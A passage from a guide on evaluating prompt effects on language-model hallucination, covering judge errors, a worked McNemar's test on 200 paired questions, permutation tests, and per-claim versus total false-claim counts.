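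6. Don't tell the judge which prompt produced a response. Check some of its verdicts by hand for each prompt, including verdicts on abstentions.

Errors by the judge can distort an instruction's measured effect. The judge in AbstentionBench agreed with human labels on 88% of the responses checked but missed 17% of the abstentions. Suppose an instruction raises abstention from 10% to 40%, and a similar judge counts every abstention it misses as a hallucination. False alarms then add 6.8 percentage points to the measured hallucination rate, up from 1.7 without the instruction, so the instruction could look harmful even if it reduced invention. The AbstentionBench judge was also given a label saying whether each question called for abstention, which may have influenced its verdicts.

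### An example with 200 questions

Suppose an experimenter asks a model the same 200 questions with an old prompt and a new one, and hallucinations rise from 40 to 58. We can then compare the two answers to each question.

| | New prompt: hallucination | New prompt: no hallucination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old prompt: hallucination | 28 | 12 |
| Old prompt: no hallucination | 30 | 130 |

McNemar's test uses only the 42 questions where the outcome changed. If the new instruction had no effect on the hallucination rate, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and we would expect about 21 of each. With $b = 30$ hallucinations only under the new prompt and $c = 12$ only under the old one, the test statistic is

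$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(30-12)^2}{30+12} = \frac{324}{42} \approx 7.7.$$

A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 0.6% of the time. A continuity correction, which makes the test slightly stricter, lowers the statistic to 6.9 and raises the probability to about 0.9%. Treating the paired results as two unrelated sets of 200 questions would lower the statistic to 4.4 and raise the probability to about 4%.

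The rate rose by 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 15 points. The new prompt therefore probably increases hallucination on questions like these, but by how much is quite uncertain. To find out why, the experimenter should examine the two groups of questions separately. If most of the 30 new hallucinations are on questions the model should have declined, the instruction probably discouraged it from declining. If most are on questions it had always answered correctly, the instruction probably interfered with its recall.

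This calculation uses one outcome per question and prompt. If each prompt is run five times on 200 questions, the 1,000 results aren't independent, because a question that is hard on one run is likely to be hard on the next. One solution is to calculate each question's hallucination rate under each prompt and use a paired permutation test, as Kalai and colleagues did for their scores. A computer randomly swaps the "old" and "new" labels within each question thousands of times and counts how often the difference between the prompts is at least as large as the observed one.

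### An example with longer answers

When an instruction makes answers longer, the error rate per claim can fall while the number of false claims rises. For example, a model's usual answer might contain 10 claims, 2 of them false (20%), while an answer written under an instruction to be thorough might contain 30 claims, 4 of them false (about 13%).

| Prompt | Claims | False claims | Error rate per claim |
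| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| "Be thorough" | 30 | 4 | 13.3% |

The error rate per claim has fallen by a third, but the answer now contains twice as many false claims. The longer answer may be better for someone who wants as much material as possible and will check every claim, but worse for someone who will act on it without checking. A test that checks only a fixed number of claims per answer, such as the first five, would miss the increase in the total number of false claims.

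The experimenter can learn more by marking the claims that appear in both answers. If the thorough answer repeats the original 10 claims, including the 2 false ones, the instruction hasn't made those claims any less reliable. It has added 20 claims, 2 of them false.
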